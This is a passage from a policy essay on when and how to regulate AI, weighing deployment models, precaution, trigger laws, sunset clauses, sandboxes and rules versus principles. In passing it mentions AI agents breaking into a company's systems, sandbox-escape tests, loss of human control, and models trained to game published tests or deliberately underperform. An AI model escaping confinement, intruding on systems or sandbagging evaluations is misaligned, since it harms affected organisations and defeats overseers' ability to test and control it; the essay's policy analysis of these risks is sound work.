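If deployment is permanent, waiting forgoes a period of benefits but avoids the loss, because the government deploys only if the system proves safe. If the government can withdraw the system early, deploying at once is much better. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it would face the same gamble a period later with only 10 to gain and an expected loss of 15, so it would never deploy. Deploying now is then the better choice again, although the danger is as great as before.

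Small changes to the numbers can reverse the choice. With permanent deployment and perfect learning, waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above one in fourteen, or about 7 percent. If the government waits for an imperfect test, the test has to catch at least 71 percent of dangerous systems to justify the delay. A legislature that orders a pause without funding good tests may delay deployment and gain little from it.

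### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

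Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one slightly lowers the probability that it will. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. While nothing happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

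A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If both technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

Q<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

Here Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates. η is the chance of getting stuck, δ is the damage as a multiple of output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The illustration sets g<sub>O</sub> at 2 percent, ρ at 4 percent and η at one half, while δ ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors.

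If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the condition holds for about 3 percent of sectors after 20 years and 78 percent after 40. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the figures are 5 percent and 30 percent, and full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because it makes a future disaster larger. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years of delay matter little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster growth instead favours earlier adoption.

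The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. If it took two years, the same condition would allow full adoption within 12 years in the 2.6 percent case. The dates are less useful to a lawmaker than the general result that people should adopt a dangerous and partly irreversible technology gradually.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with the most dangerous uses. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on AI delays adoption in every sector but cannot change the order. A separate tax for each sector could change it, if the government knew enough to set the rates. A simpler policy lets low-damage sectors choose when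 to adopt and bars high-damage ones from adopting until a set date. This policy requires only a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous, and it supports regulating those uses first.

### When only use reveals the harm

All of this assumes that we learn about harms over time, even if few people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where a harm shows up only if people use the system, and shows up sooner if they use it more.

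Suppose a system yields 10 per period and has a 40 percent chance of causing damage of 30 per period. The expected loss in the first period is 2, so a government that could learn nothing from using the system would never allow it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, and the government can then withdraw a harmful one, the second period is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Adoption is then worth 4 in total, so the information gained justifies the early loss.

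Gans works out how each kind of learning changes early adoption, compared with when nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the system | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

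Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Lab learning works when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory, and governments rely on it for medicines and building materials. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may look harmless in the short term but affect behaviour more broadly once it is deployed. The AISI tests of sandbox escapes, by contrast, measured a dangerous ability before release. Pre-release testing therefore suits dangerous capabilities better than slow social effects, for which a small, reversible release may reveal more.

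Governments can also prepare for harm before they know whether it will occur. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, in tamper-proof archives that would expose faked historical records, and in alternative AI designs. Safer nuclear designs lost ground because military needs shaped early nuclear power. Similarly, if one AI design dominates before its harms appear, regulators may have no practical substitute.

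### Taxes, trials and speed limits

The standard economic remedy for an externality is to charge whoever causes it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that this fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a product would earn $50 million, and society believes it has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the product should stay off the market. A developer who puts the chance at 1 percent expects to pay only $10 million and releases it. The developer would therefore take too much risk even if it could pay for a disaster in full, which the previous section argued companies cannot do.

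The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the expected damage, using its own estimate. In the model, this works for the final decision on release, since a tax that takes all the revenue from a harmful product will keep it off the market. It does not work for early trials, because the number of people a developer includes in a trial depends on what it expects to find, which the regulator cannot observe. If the tax depended on what developers reported, they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

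Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose regulating in two stages. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After seeing the results, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. This achieves the best possible outcome in their model, even when companies cannot pay for all the damage. Britain's financial regulator introduced a similar scheme for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. A sufficiently complicated tax would have the same effect if it confiscated the revenue of any company that exceeded the right trial size, because it would also impose a firm limit.

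The scheme assumes that withdrawal ends the harm. This is realistic for software that runs on a company's own servers, but not for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers the harder case, where a technology's scale can only increase. People learn both by expanding it and by waiting, but expansion risks permanent harm and waiting delays the benefits.

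One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gives less weight to harm than society does, or more weight to gains. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. If the company has worse news, it may slow down voluntarily. Because the company gives harm relatively little weight, any evidence that worries it enough to hold back should worry society at least as much, so society benefits from the restraint.

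Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer's preferences and way of learning. When the technology has finitely many possible levels, they also prove that this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. The regulator does not need to know what the developer wants or believes, which is a large advantage over a tax. But it needs a sound estimate of the danger and the power to enforce the cap, and the paper leaves open who should set the cap and at what level.

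Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They published this version of the paper in June 2026, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the following month. One incident does not refute them, but it shows how quickly a judgement based on the absence of harm can become outdated.

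### When slowing down buys no safety

Time is useful only if someone uses it to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating a powerful model from the danger of building a stronger one. It defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI and models its monthly rate as (h + kv)e<sup>−S</sup>, where h is the danger from the current model, v is the pace of progress, k is the danger of each step forward, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

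Slower development spreads the same steps over more months. The steps carry the same total danger, but people spend longer living with dangerous models. If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, cutting the share of computing power that a laboratory uses for capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent delays the end of development by a year and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers that probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. The same pause raises the probability if it begins after month 12.8.

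Recent proposals to pace frontier AI usually promise to cap danger and to limit delay so that a rival does not take the lead. Gan asks whether one law can guarantee both. In the scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the law allows 12 more. Without safety research, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the work takes longer than the 30 months available, and no policy can meet both limits.

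Gan also describes a policy that keeps both if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models on the original schedule while using its spare computing power for safety research. At that level of productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13 percent of the total value over five years.

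These figures are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. Gan cites other forecasters and surveys that put the risk of disaster between 5 and 25 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and the model assumes that laboratories comply. A legislature should therefore find out how productive safety research is before it promises both safety and speed.

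Even a strict ceiling on monthly risk can allow a large total risk over time. Gan's ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for all companies together. If the danger stayed at that level for 30 months, the probability of a catastrophe would be 1 − e<sup>−0.0492 × 30</sup>, or 77 percent. A lawmaker who cares about the total risk over the whole period should therefore set a limit on it.

### The precautionary principle

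International law contains a simpler version of this reasoning. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is the best-known legal form of the precautionary principle. It does not require a ban, and it covers only measures that are worth their cost.

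Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require anyone introducing a product to prove first that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a requirement forbids every course of action, including regulation. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning, and slow approval of a medicine leaves patients untreated. Sunstein would keep a precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, above all those whose probability nobody can estimate. Even then, he would have governments consider what a precaution costs and look for the cheapest one that works.

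Irreversibility alone is too broad a test, as Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. Almost every loss is irreversible in some sense, including money spent on a needless safeguard. An AI agent that deletes someone's only copy of a photograph has done irreversible harm, but that harm would not justify a body of law.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If an AI system would have found a treatment this year, approving the system next year won't help patients who die before then. In the worked example, waiting is worth 9 and permanent deployment 5, so if delay also caused a lasting loss of more than 4, the government should deploy at once. Regulation can reduce innovation even before it takes effect. Gans cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent when courts seemed likely to extend product liability.

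This objection defeats any rule that counts only the risks of acting, but the two kinds of loss are still not equal. People can still deploy the system after a needless delay and help everyone who falls ill later, whereas they cannot correct anything after a catastrophe that ends human control. That is a reason to give the catastrophe extra, but not unlimited, weight. Going ahead would still be better if the catastrophe were unlikely enough or the delay harmful enough.

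### What changes when harm crosses borders

Each of these models has a single regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that countries will have to cooperate when AI systems cause harm across borders, because a national government, like a private company, does not bear all the harm its decisions cause. Suppose a safeguard costs one country $10 billion a year and prevents an average of $100 billion a year in damage worldwide. If the country would suffer 5 percent of that damage, it saves only $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to act alone, even though the world would gain $90 billion.

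One careless country can also undo what the others achieve. If ten countries each have an AI industry with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a global disaster, the total risk is 9.6 percent a year. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls to 1.9 percent. But if the riskiest work then moves to the tenth country and raises its risk to 10 percent, the total rises to 10.8 percent, higher than before anyone acted.

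By contrast, a country that forbids discrimination in hiring protects its own job applicants even if its neighbours do nothing. Governments of large markets can also influence foreign companies by barring products that break their rules. This works well for a hiring tool whose maker wants customers there, but it does not stop an engineered disease or a cyberattack, which can harm a country without being sold there.

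Competition also limits how long one country can slow AI development for safety. In Gan's scenario, a rival needs about 12 months to catch up, so the leading country can't delay longer than that without losing its lead. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, staying below the risk ceiling by slowing development takes 25 months, and the country would have to either break its own safety rule or lose its lead. An agreement with the rival could prevent this dilemma, so for this kind of harm international negotiation may need to start before the national law is complete.

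### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

States may already owe one another some of this care. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal considered a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged land in Washington State. It held that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state's territory. International courts have since developed this into a general duty of due diligence, under which states must take reasonable steps to prevent significant environmental harm across borders but need not guarantee success. The International Court of Justice applied that duty to climate change in an advisory opinion in July 2025.

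Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend the argument to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate the development of AI, because many experts see a non-trivial chance that AI will cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the duty of states to protect the right to life.

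The argument's first step has a weak point. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become a general part of international law, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward that status. Human rights duties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, although this limit matters less when a threat affects everyone, including the state's own population.

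Even if states have this duty, it leaves most regulatory choices to them. Due diligence does not specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is acceptable, and few courts could order a powerful state to comply. Human rights treaties also require states to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, so preventing catastrophe does not take priority merely because it is a legal duty. The argument is more useful for rebutting a government's claim that it is free to do nothing than for setting priorities.

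### Which failures remove the means of repair

After many AI failures, people can still repair at least some of the damage or prevent more of it, but a few failures take away their ability to do either.

| Failure | What people can still do | Can one country protect its own residents? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's software wrongly refuses a loan | Reverse the decision and pay compensation | Yes |
| A hiring tool discriminates | Correct or withdraw it and compensate applicants | Yes |
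| A company leaks scans of people's faces | Pay compensation and prevent further leaks, but not recover the scans | Partly |
| A medical system causes a death | Compensate the family and protect later patients | Mostly |
| The public can download a model that helps build weapons | Prepare defences, but not recall the copies | No |
| People lose the ability to stop a powerful AI system | Perhaps very little | No |

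A death is as irreversible as any harm in the table, and the victim's family can fairly demand strict law. But hospitals, courts and regulators are still there after the mistake and can prevent the next one. Losing control of a powerful system is worse in one respect, because it also prevents people from correcting other errors, including errors in the law. To repair a failure, people must notice it, have the authority to order a change and have the technical ability to carry it out. If any of these is missing, a failure that looks reversible may become permanent.

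This argument supports giving early priority to requirements that make it possible to correct mistakes, such as monitoring, incident reporting, and the ability to stop or recall a system. With these in place, a legislature that gets its fairness standard wrong can improve it later. The argument does not make fairness less important or justify delaying laws against discrimination that people are suffering now, especially where existing agencies can enforce them.

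The worked example shows roughly how much such a safeguard is worth. If the government cannot withdraw the system, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 9. If it can, deploying now is worth 17.5, so making withdrawal possible is worthwhile as long as it uses up less than the 8.5 difference. This gain depends on withdrawal actually working, because a government that deploys the system in the mistaken belief that it can withdraw it gets 5, when waiting would have given it 9.

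## Should the law be written early, or after the evidence is in?

A legislature that wants AI systems to stay correctable still has to decide when to write the law. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, people can control it, but they know too little about the harm it will do to society to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

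The motor car shows why both early and late regulation are difficult. Chesterman recalls in *When to Regulate AI* that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of cars in 1906 and worried mainly about the dust they threw up. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. Governments know about the harm, but cutting the emissions is expensive and unpopular.

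Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised keeping several technical options open, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have undervalued, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He asked how long people would take to discover a mistake and what it would cost to put right, which he called the control cost. The same questions apply to a statute. A bad law does little damage if people notice the mistake quickly and can repeal it, and much of the dispute over timing is about whether mistakes in AI laws can be noticed and corrected this way.

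The dilemma is also milder in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of cases, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Regulators can predict what an engine's exhaust will contain without predicting who will buy the engine. They have had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was new, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, or when the harm depended on how people would behave. They have also struggled when one name covered many different technologies, and the article includes AI in this group. But some AI harms are easier to predict than others. A model that helps someone produce a known pathogen creates a familiar danger, while the effect of AI companions on teenagers depends on behaviour that nobody has seen before. Lawmakers can therefore act sooner on the pathogen risk than on AI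 companions.

### Why the first law may last

Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 that standards of AI truthfulness deserved early attention. Few powerful organisations then had a stake in how AI systems speak, so lawmakers could expect little resistance. There was also little precedent to constrain the discussion, and early norms and laws could shape later ones.

That last expectation rests on research into path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. The economic historian Douglass North argued in 1990 that organisations form to profit from existing rules and then defend them. An AI law would create work for auditors, consultants and compliance departments, who could lose from its repeal. Companies that have built their products around the absence of a law will oppose one for the same reason.

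Persistence makes the first law more important, but it does not show that the law should come soon, because a bad standard would last too. Evans and colleagues warn that politically biased early rulings about what is true could survive for a long time as precedents. They also cite the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995), who distinguish choices that look bad only in hindsight from choices that people could have known were bad at the time. Careful early lawmaking can prevent only the second kind, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such choices are common.

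Resistance has grown since 2021. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, The Regulatory Review, February 2026) describes reports that the US government pressed the European Union to loosen its AI Act, especially for very large American companies. The easy period that Evans and colleagues described is probably over for general-purpose chatbots, but it may continue for kinds of AI that have few customers so far.

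Calls to act early have also become more popular. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement on AI and the economy. It warns of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), and calls for work to understand the economics of AI and for new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" (MIT Stone Center, 2026). Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, compared the situation to driving in fog (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), he wanted to know exactly which actions he would be endorsing, since people who agree that something must be done may accept the first proposal they see.

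### Cochrane's case for waiting

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks governments should wait to regulate AI until they have experience of what it does. In an essay that Sooran quotes at length in *Cochrane's Law*, Cochrane argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a major technology. A safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. People worked out those rules from decades of flying. He adds that early restrictions have drawbacks their supporters tend to overlook, and that established companies use regulation to keep out rivals.

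Other economists, including Daron Acemoglu, treat the unpredictability of AI as a reason to pay more attention to it now. Cochrane draws the opposite lesson in the conclusion reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, arguing that governments cannot act on consequences nobody can foresee. In a 2026 podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he responded to the economists' statement by saying that anyone who wants to regulate should first document a market failure and show that the regulation would fix it. He said governments can respond to job losses from AI if they happen. He is especially worried about laws that require permission before release, because he thinks a government that inspects chatbots in advance will be tempted to censor them.

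Learning from experience worked in aviation because, after each crash, regulators and manufacturers could still prevent the next one. It fails when a harm removes the means of repair. Cochrane's test of market failure is fair, and some AI harms already meet it, such as damage to outsiders that exceeds everything the company owns. He also ends his essay by telling readers to relax because "It's going to be great", even though he says nobody can make that kind of forecast.

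His example of nuclear power is harder to answer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success for precaution. Engineers and regulators knew little about rare accidents, so they built in several layers of protection, and the article puts the expected radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 at zero. But it also estimates that pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. If strict rules kept reactors from replacing coal plants, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Lawmakers who want early precautions for AI should therefore ask what people will use instead of AI in the meantime.

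### Sticky statutes and a moving target

Even a well-meant early law can be hard to remove. In the Lawfare essay *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) give the example of California's furniture flammability rule. It became in effect a national standard and spread the use of flame retardants whose harm to health people understood only later. Requiring audits also achieves little if the government employs nobody who can evaluate them.

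They would leave most problems to the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot defames somebody or an autonomous machine injures a passer-by, courts can ask the usual questions about fault and defective design. Each lawsuit also brings out facts that no legislature could have known in advance. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that the procedures for changing a rule are so burdensome that American agencies often don't try. Detailed rules can also favour large companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

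However, courts mostly act after the damage is done, and a judgment does little good if the company cannot pay it. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may justify statutes, as long as the statutes are targeted and temporary.

Writing AI law is also difficult because the technology keeps changing during drafting. Leicht illustrates this with the EU AI Act in *A Moving Target*, written just after the US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Act's drafters first focused on particular applications. When general-purpose models became central, they added thresholds based on the computation used in training. Developers then found that models performed better when they computed for longer while answering, so training compute became a poorer guide to which models needed regulation.

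Leicht sees no reliable way to predict the next change. Investment in chips is a poor guide because the same chips serve many methods, and by the time economic statistics show an effect, it may be too late to prepare. He concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write a comprehensive AI law. But he opposed the moratorium, and he supports measures that do not depend on how AI works, such as whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing. He points out that even liability law depends on the technology, since autonomous agents make it unclear who is responsible. This is also a problem for Dickinson and Frazier, who rely on the courts.

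His own guess about where AI was heading has held up well. He expected agents that work alone for longer and longer, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and these are now the leading companies' main products. He could not have been sure of this in 2025, but some forecasts may be good enough to support a law for a year or two.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between bad early rules and no rules, because it assumes that lawmakers have only one attempt. Lawmakers can amend a law when they learn more. Waiting is also a decision with consequences, which Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. The possibility of amendment is a good answer to the claim that early mistakes are permanent, but they admit that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that rules usually persist even when evidence suggests changing them.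 Amendment therefore protects against early mistakes only if somebody has the duty, staff and political support to carry it out.

Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that governments increasingly design AI rules to gain an advantage over rival states in the name of national security, and that this distorts what countries can learn from each other's laws. A government that waits to see how foreign rules work may therefore learn less than it hopes.

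### Exploding boilers and synthetic media

According to Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, authorities in the early days of steam trains feared that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The example is good evidence that early regulators can concentrate on the wrong danger, but weak evidence for waiting. An exploding boiler was a visible, physical hazard that people could recognise without decades of social experience.

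American steamboats had the same problem, and Congress did regulate their boilers, as John Burke recounts in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied the causes of explosions and proposed detailed regulations in 1836. Two years later Congress required regular inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and the explosions continued. In 1852 it required pressure tests, set limits and licensed engineers, and deaths fell. The early requirement did little without detailed rules. But Congress took sixteen years to adopt those rules after the evidence was available, so a promise to legislate once the evidence is in may not be reliable.

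On 25 November 2022, China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. The rules required providers to tell users about synthetic content and label it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. In *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, Neuillé (2025) describes how the new product made the rules, including their vocabulary, look obsolete. China adopted separate measures on generative AI in May 2023, which took effect that August.

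The rules did not account for how many people would soon use chatbots, or for what, but they were not obsolete. Their definition of deep synthesis already included systems that write text and answer questions, and the 2023 measures required providers to label images and videos in accordance with the earlier rules. That duty remained, but the rest of the framework needed additions. China made them in less than nine months, which shows that an early law need not be permanent. But a single powerful agency led the work, and a divided legislature would probably have taken longer.

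### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also write a law now and let later events decide when it applies. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes several versions. The legislature chooses something to measure, sets a threshold and specifies what happens, without a further vote, when the measurement crosses it. If job losses pass the threshold, for example, extra unemployment benefits begin. A sliding scale tightens requirements gradually. With a decision tree, the legislature prepares different laws for different outcomes, such as restrictions if AI harms children's education and more funding if it helps.

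Several AI companies have made similar promises to add safeguards when their models reach certain abilities. Skladany considers the promises inadequate because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is sufficient.

A government statistical office can measure job losses. Its figures come late, but the government can pay benefits late too. A trigger based on dangerous abilities is much harder to design. Leicht warns that if a panel of experts decides when the law applies, companies cannot predict the decision. If the law relies on a published test instead, developers can train their models to get a particular score or deliberately make them underperform. The agency would need to run its own unpublished tests, with access to the models before release.

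The trigger also has to be low enough to allow for rapid progress. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 800, and the best scores double every four months. If the agency tests once a year and companies then have four months to comply, scores could double four times before the safeguards are in place. The trigger would have to be 800/2<sup>4</sup>, or 50. With tests every three months and one month to comply, it could be 400. In general, if danger begins at D, scores double every d months, and the testing interval and compliance period add up to m months, the trigger should be no higher than D × 2<sup>−m/d</sup>.

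A trigger of 50 would apply to many harmless models. Dickinson and Frazier make the same complaint about bills that set thresholds in training compute, which more and more ordinary models will cross. Faster testing allows a higher trigger, so funding the testing agency also reduces the burden on companies. If a single new model could jump past both the trigger and the danger level, periodic testing is not enough. The law would have to require a test before each release, or before internal use if that would already be dangerous.

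Another obstacle is political. Leicht doubts that legislators will work hard for a law that has no visible effect until some future date, since voters reward action they can see.

### Expiry dates and delayed starts

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because supporters of a law then have to show that it works. They would also have the law specify in advance who will review it, what the reviewers will measure, and which findings will lead to repeal or revision. An independent auditor is a better reviewer than the agency that enforces the law, because the agency has an interest in keeping it.

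Legislators set an expiry date without knowing how fast AI will change. If a danger appears in the first year of a five-year law, they have to act early anyway. If it appears in the fifth, the law may lapse during a political deadlock, just when people need it. A rule that prevents every accident also leaves its supporters with no accidents to cite when they argue for renewing it. Automatic expiry is therefore reasonable for a reporting format but risky for a safeguard against irreversible harm.

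Dickinson and Frazier also suggest sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the government can enforce it, for example until it has experts who can evaluate what companies submit. This would prevent audits that nobody reads. However, a government that dislikes the law could keep it from ever starting by refusing to hire the experts. A deadline for the law to take effect would limit both this obstruction and the time a fast-growing danger went unregulated.

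### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial with a limited number of users, like those Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, except that the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. It differs from the software sandboxes that confine AI agents during tests. The company and the regulator agree in advance on how long the trial will last and the conditions for stopping it. Afterwards, the regulator may revise its rules for everyone else. Dickinson cites a 2021 proposal by Truby and colleagues to use regulatory sandboxes for high-risk AI because early regulation could discourage innovation.

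In a sandbox, the company usually collects the data, so the regulator needs direct access to the records and the power to run its own checks. Close cooperation can also make officials too sympathetic to the companies they supervise. A sandbox is safer than a general release because the regulator can stop the trial if harm appears quickly. But stopping it is too late if users have already downloaded a dangerous model, and a small trial may miss a harm that appears only when millions of people use the product.

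### Fixing the aim and fixing the details

A legislature can settle a general principle early and leave the detailed requirements until later, though both sides often talk as though it must either regulate early or not. For example, a statute could permanently require every AI developer to be able to stop the systems it operates. A regulator could then set rules on which shutdown tests developers must run, and those rules could expire after two years.

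Most of the case for waiting applies to the tests. Their design depends on how AI systems work, as Leicht says, and a test written for chatbots may be useless for a team of agents. The general duty requires predicting only that people will sometimes want to stop an AI system. It also follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. Human control is also one of the two areas where Chesterman sees a need for new rules. Even Dickinson, who thinks existing law already contains most of the principles we need, wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general".

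Two of the objections do apply to principles. A wrong principle may be harder to remove than a bad test, because more of the law will depend on it. Principles also give power to whoever interprets them. Cochrane asks who would decide what it means for AI to benefit society, which is a strong objection to writing that phrase into law. The objection is weaker against a duty on developers to be able to stop their systems, since an inspector can ask for a demonstration.

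A broad law can last a long time and still be hard to apply. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". Dickinson and Frazier note that courts have struggled to apply the Act to AI, and they take this as a warning against writing laws for the future. Still, judges have been able to work with that wording for half a century, whereas training compute became a doubtful measure within a few years.

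Some detailed requirements should come early as well, because they produce the evidence that legislatures are waiting for. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside tests are useful under almost any forecast, and Leicht supports them despite his doubts about comprehensive regulation. Without them, much of the evidence will stay inside the companies, and a legislature that waits five years may learn little.

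## Is one broad foundation better than many narrow rules?

A legislature that settles the aims of an AI law early still has to decide how specific each requirement should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a speed limit of 70 miles an hour as an example of a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed as an example of a principle. Most laws mix the two, so a legislature can choose between them for each requirement.

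### What each form costs

| | Rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A company can find out in advance whether it complies | A company may not know until a regulator or court decides |
| Enforcement | An inspector compares conduct with the text | An inspector has to judge each case, which costs more |
| Evasion | Companies tick boxes and look for loopholes | Companies interpret the principle in their own favour |
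| Obsolescence | Lawmakers must update it often | It can stay the same while the technology changes |
| Expertise | Lawmakers must know which safeguards work | Companies find the safeguards, but regulators must be able to judge them |

The table condenses the comparison by Schuett and colleagues, who cite the Volkswagen scandal as an example of gaming a rule. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. The cars passed the tests, but American regulators could still punish the company because the law also had a broader rule banning any device that defeats emissions controls.

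The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), asked when it is worth working out the details in advance. A rule usually costs more to write and a principle costs more to apply, so a rule pays when the same kind of case comes up often. If F is the cost of writing each requirement and c the cost of applying it to one case, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

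(F<sub>rule</sub> − F<sub>principle</sub>)/(c<sub>principle</sub> − c<sub>rule</sub>).

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to research and write and $20,000 to apply, while a principle costs $1 million to write and $200,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 50 cases. An agency that checks thousands of lending systems should write the rule, but one that reviews 20 new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) a year would need two and a half years to recover the extra cost of writing it, and the rule might be obsolete by then.

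This calculation leaves out the harm that each form prevents. A detailed rule can be worth writing for a rare case if a mistake would be catastrophic and lawmakers know what to require. The difference also shrinks over time, because companies learn more about what a principle means from each court ruling on it.

### One testing duty at three levels of detail

Schuett and colleagues describe how a legislature could word a duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The most general version requires "adequate methods" of testing. A middle version lists the kinds of ability to test, brings in independent testers and requires companies to consider the results before release. The most specific version prescribes the whole testing procedure.

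Suppose a company has a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A narrow rule forbids releasing the model if it answers more than half the questions on a specified 200-question test correctly. The model scores 45 percent on its own, but 70 percent when it can search the web and use laboratory software. If the rule's drafters did not think of such tools, the company can comply by testing the model without them, and then release it.

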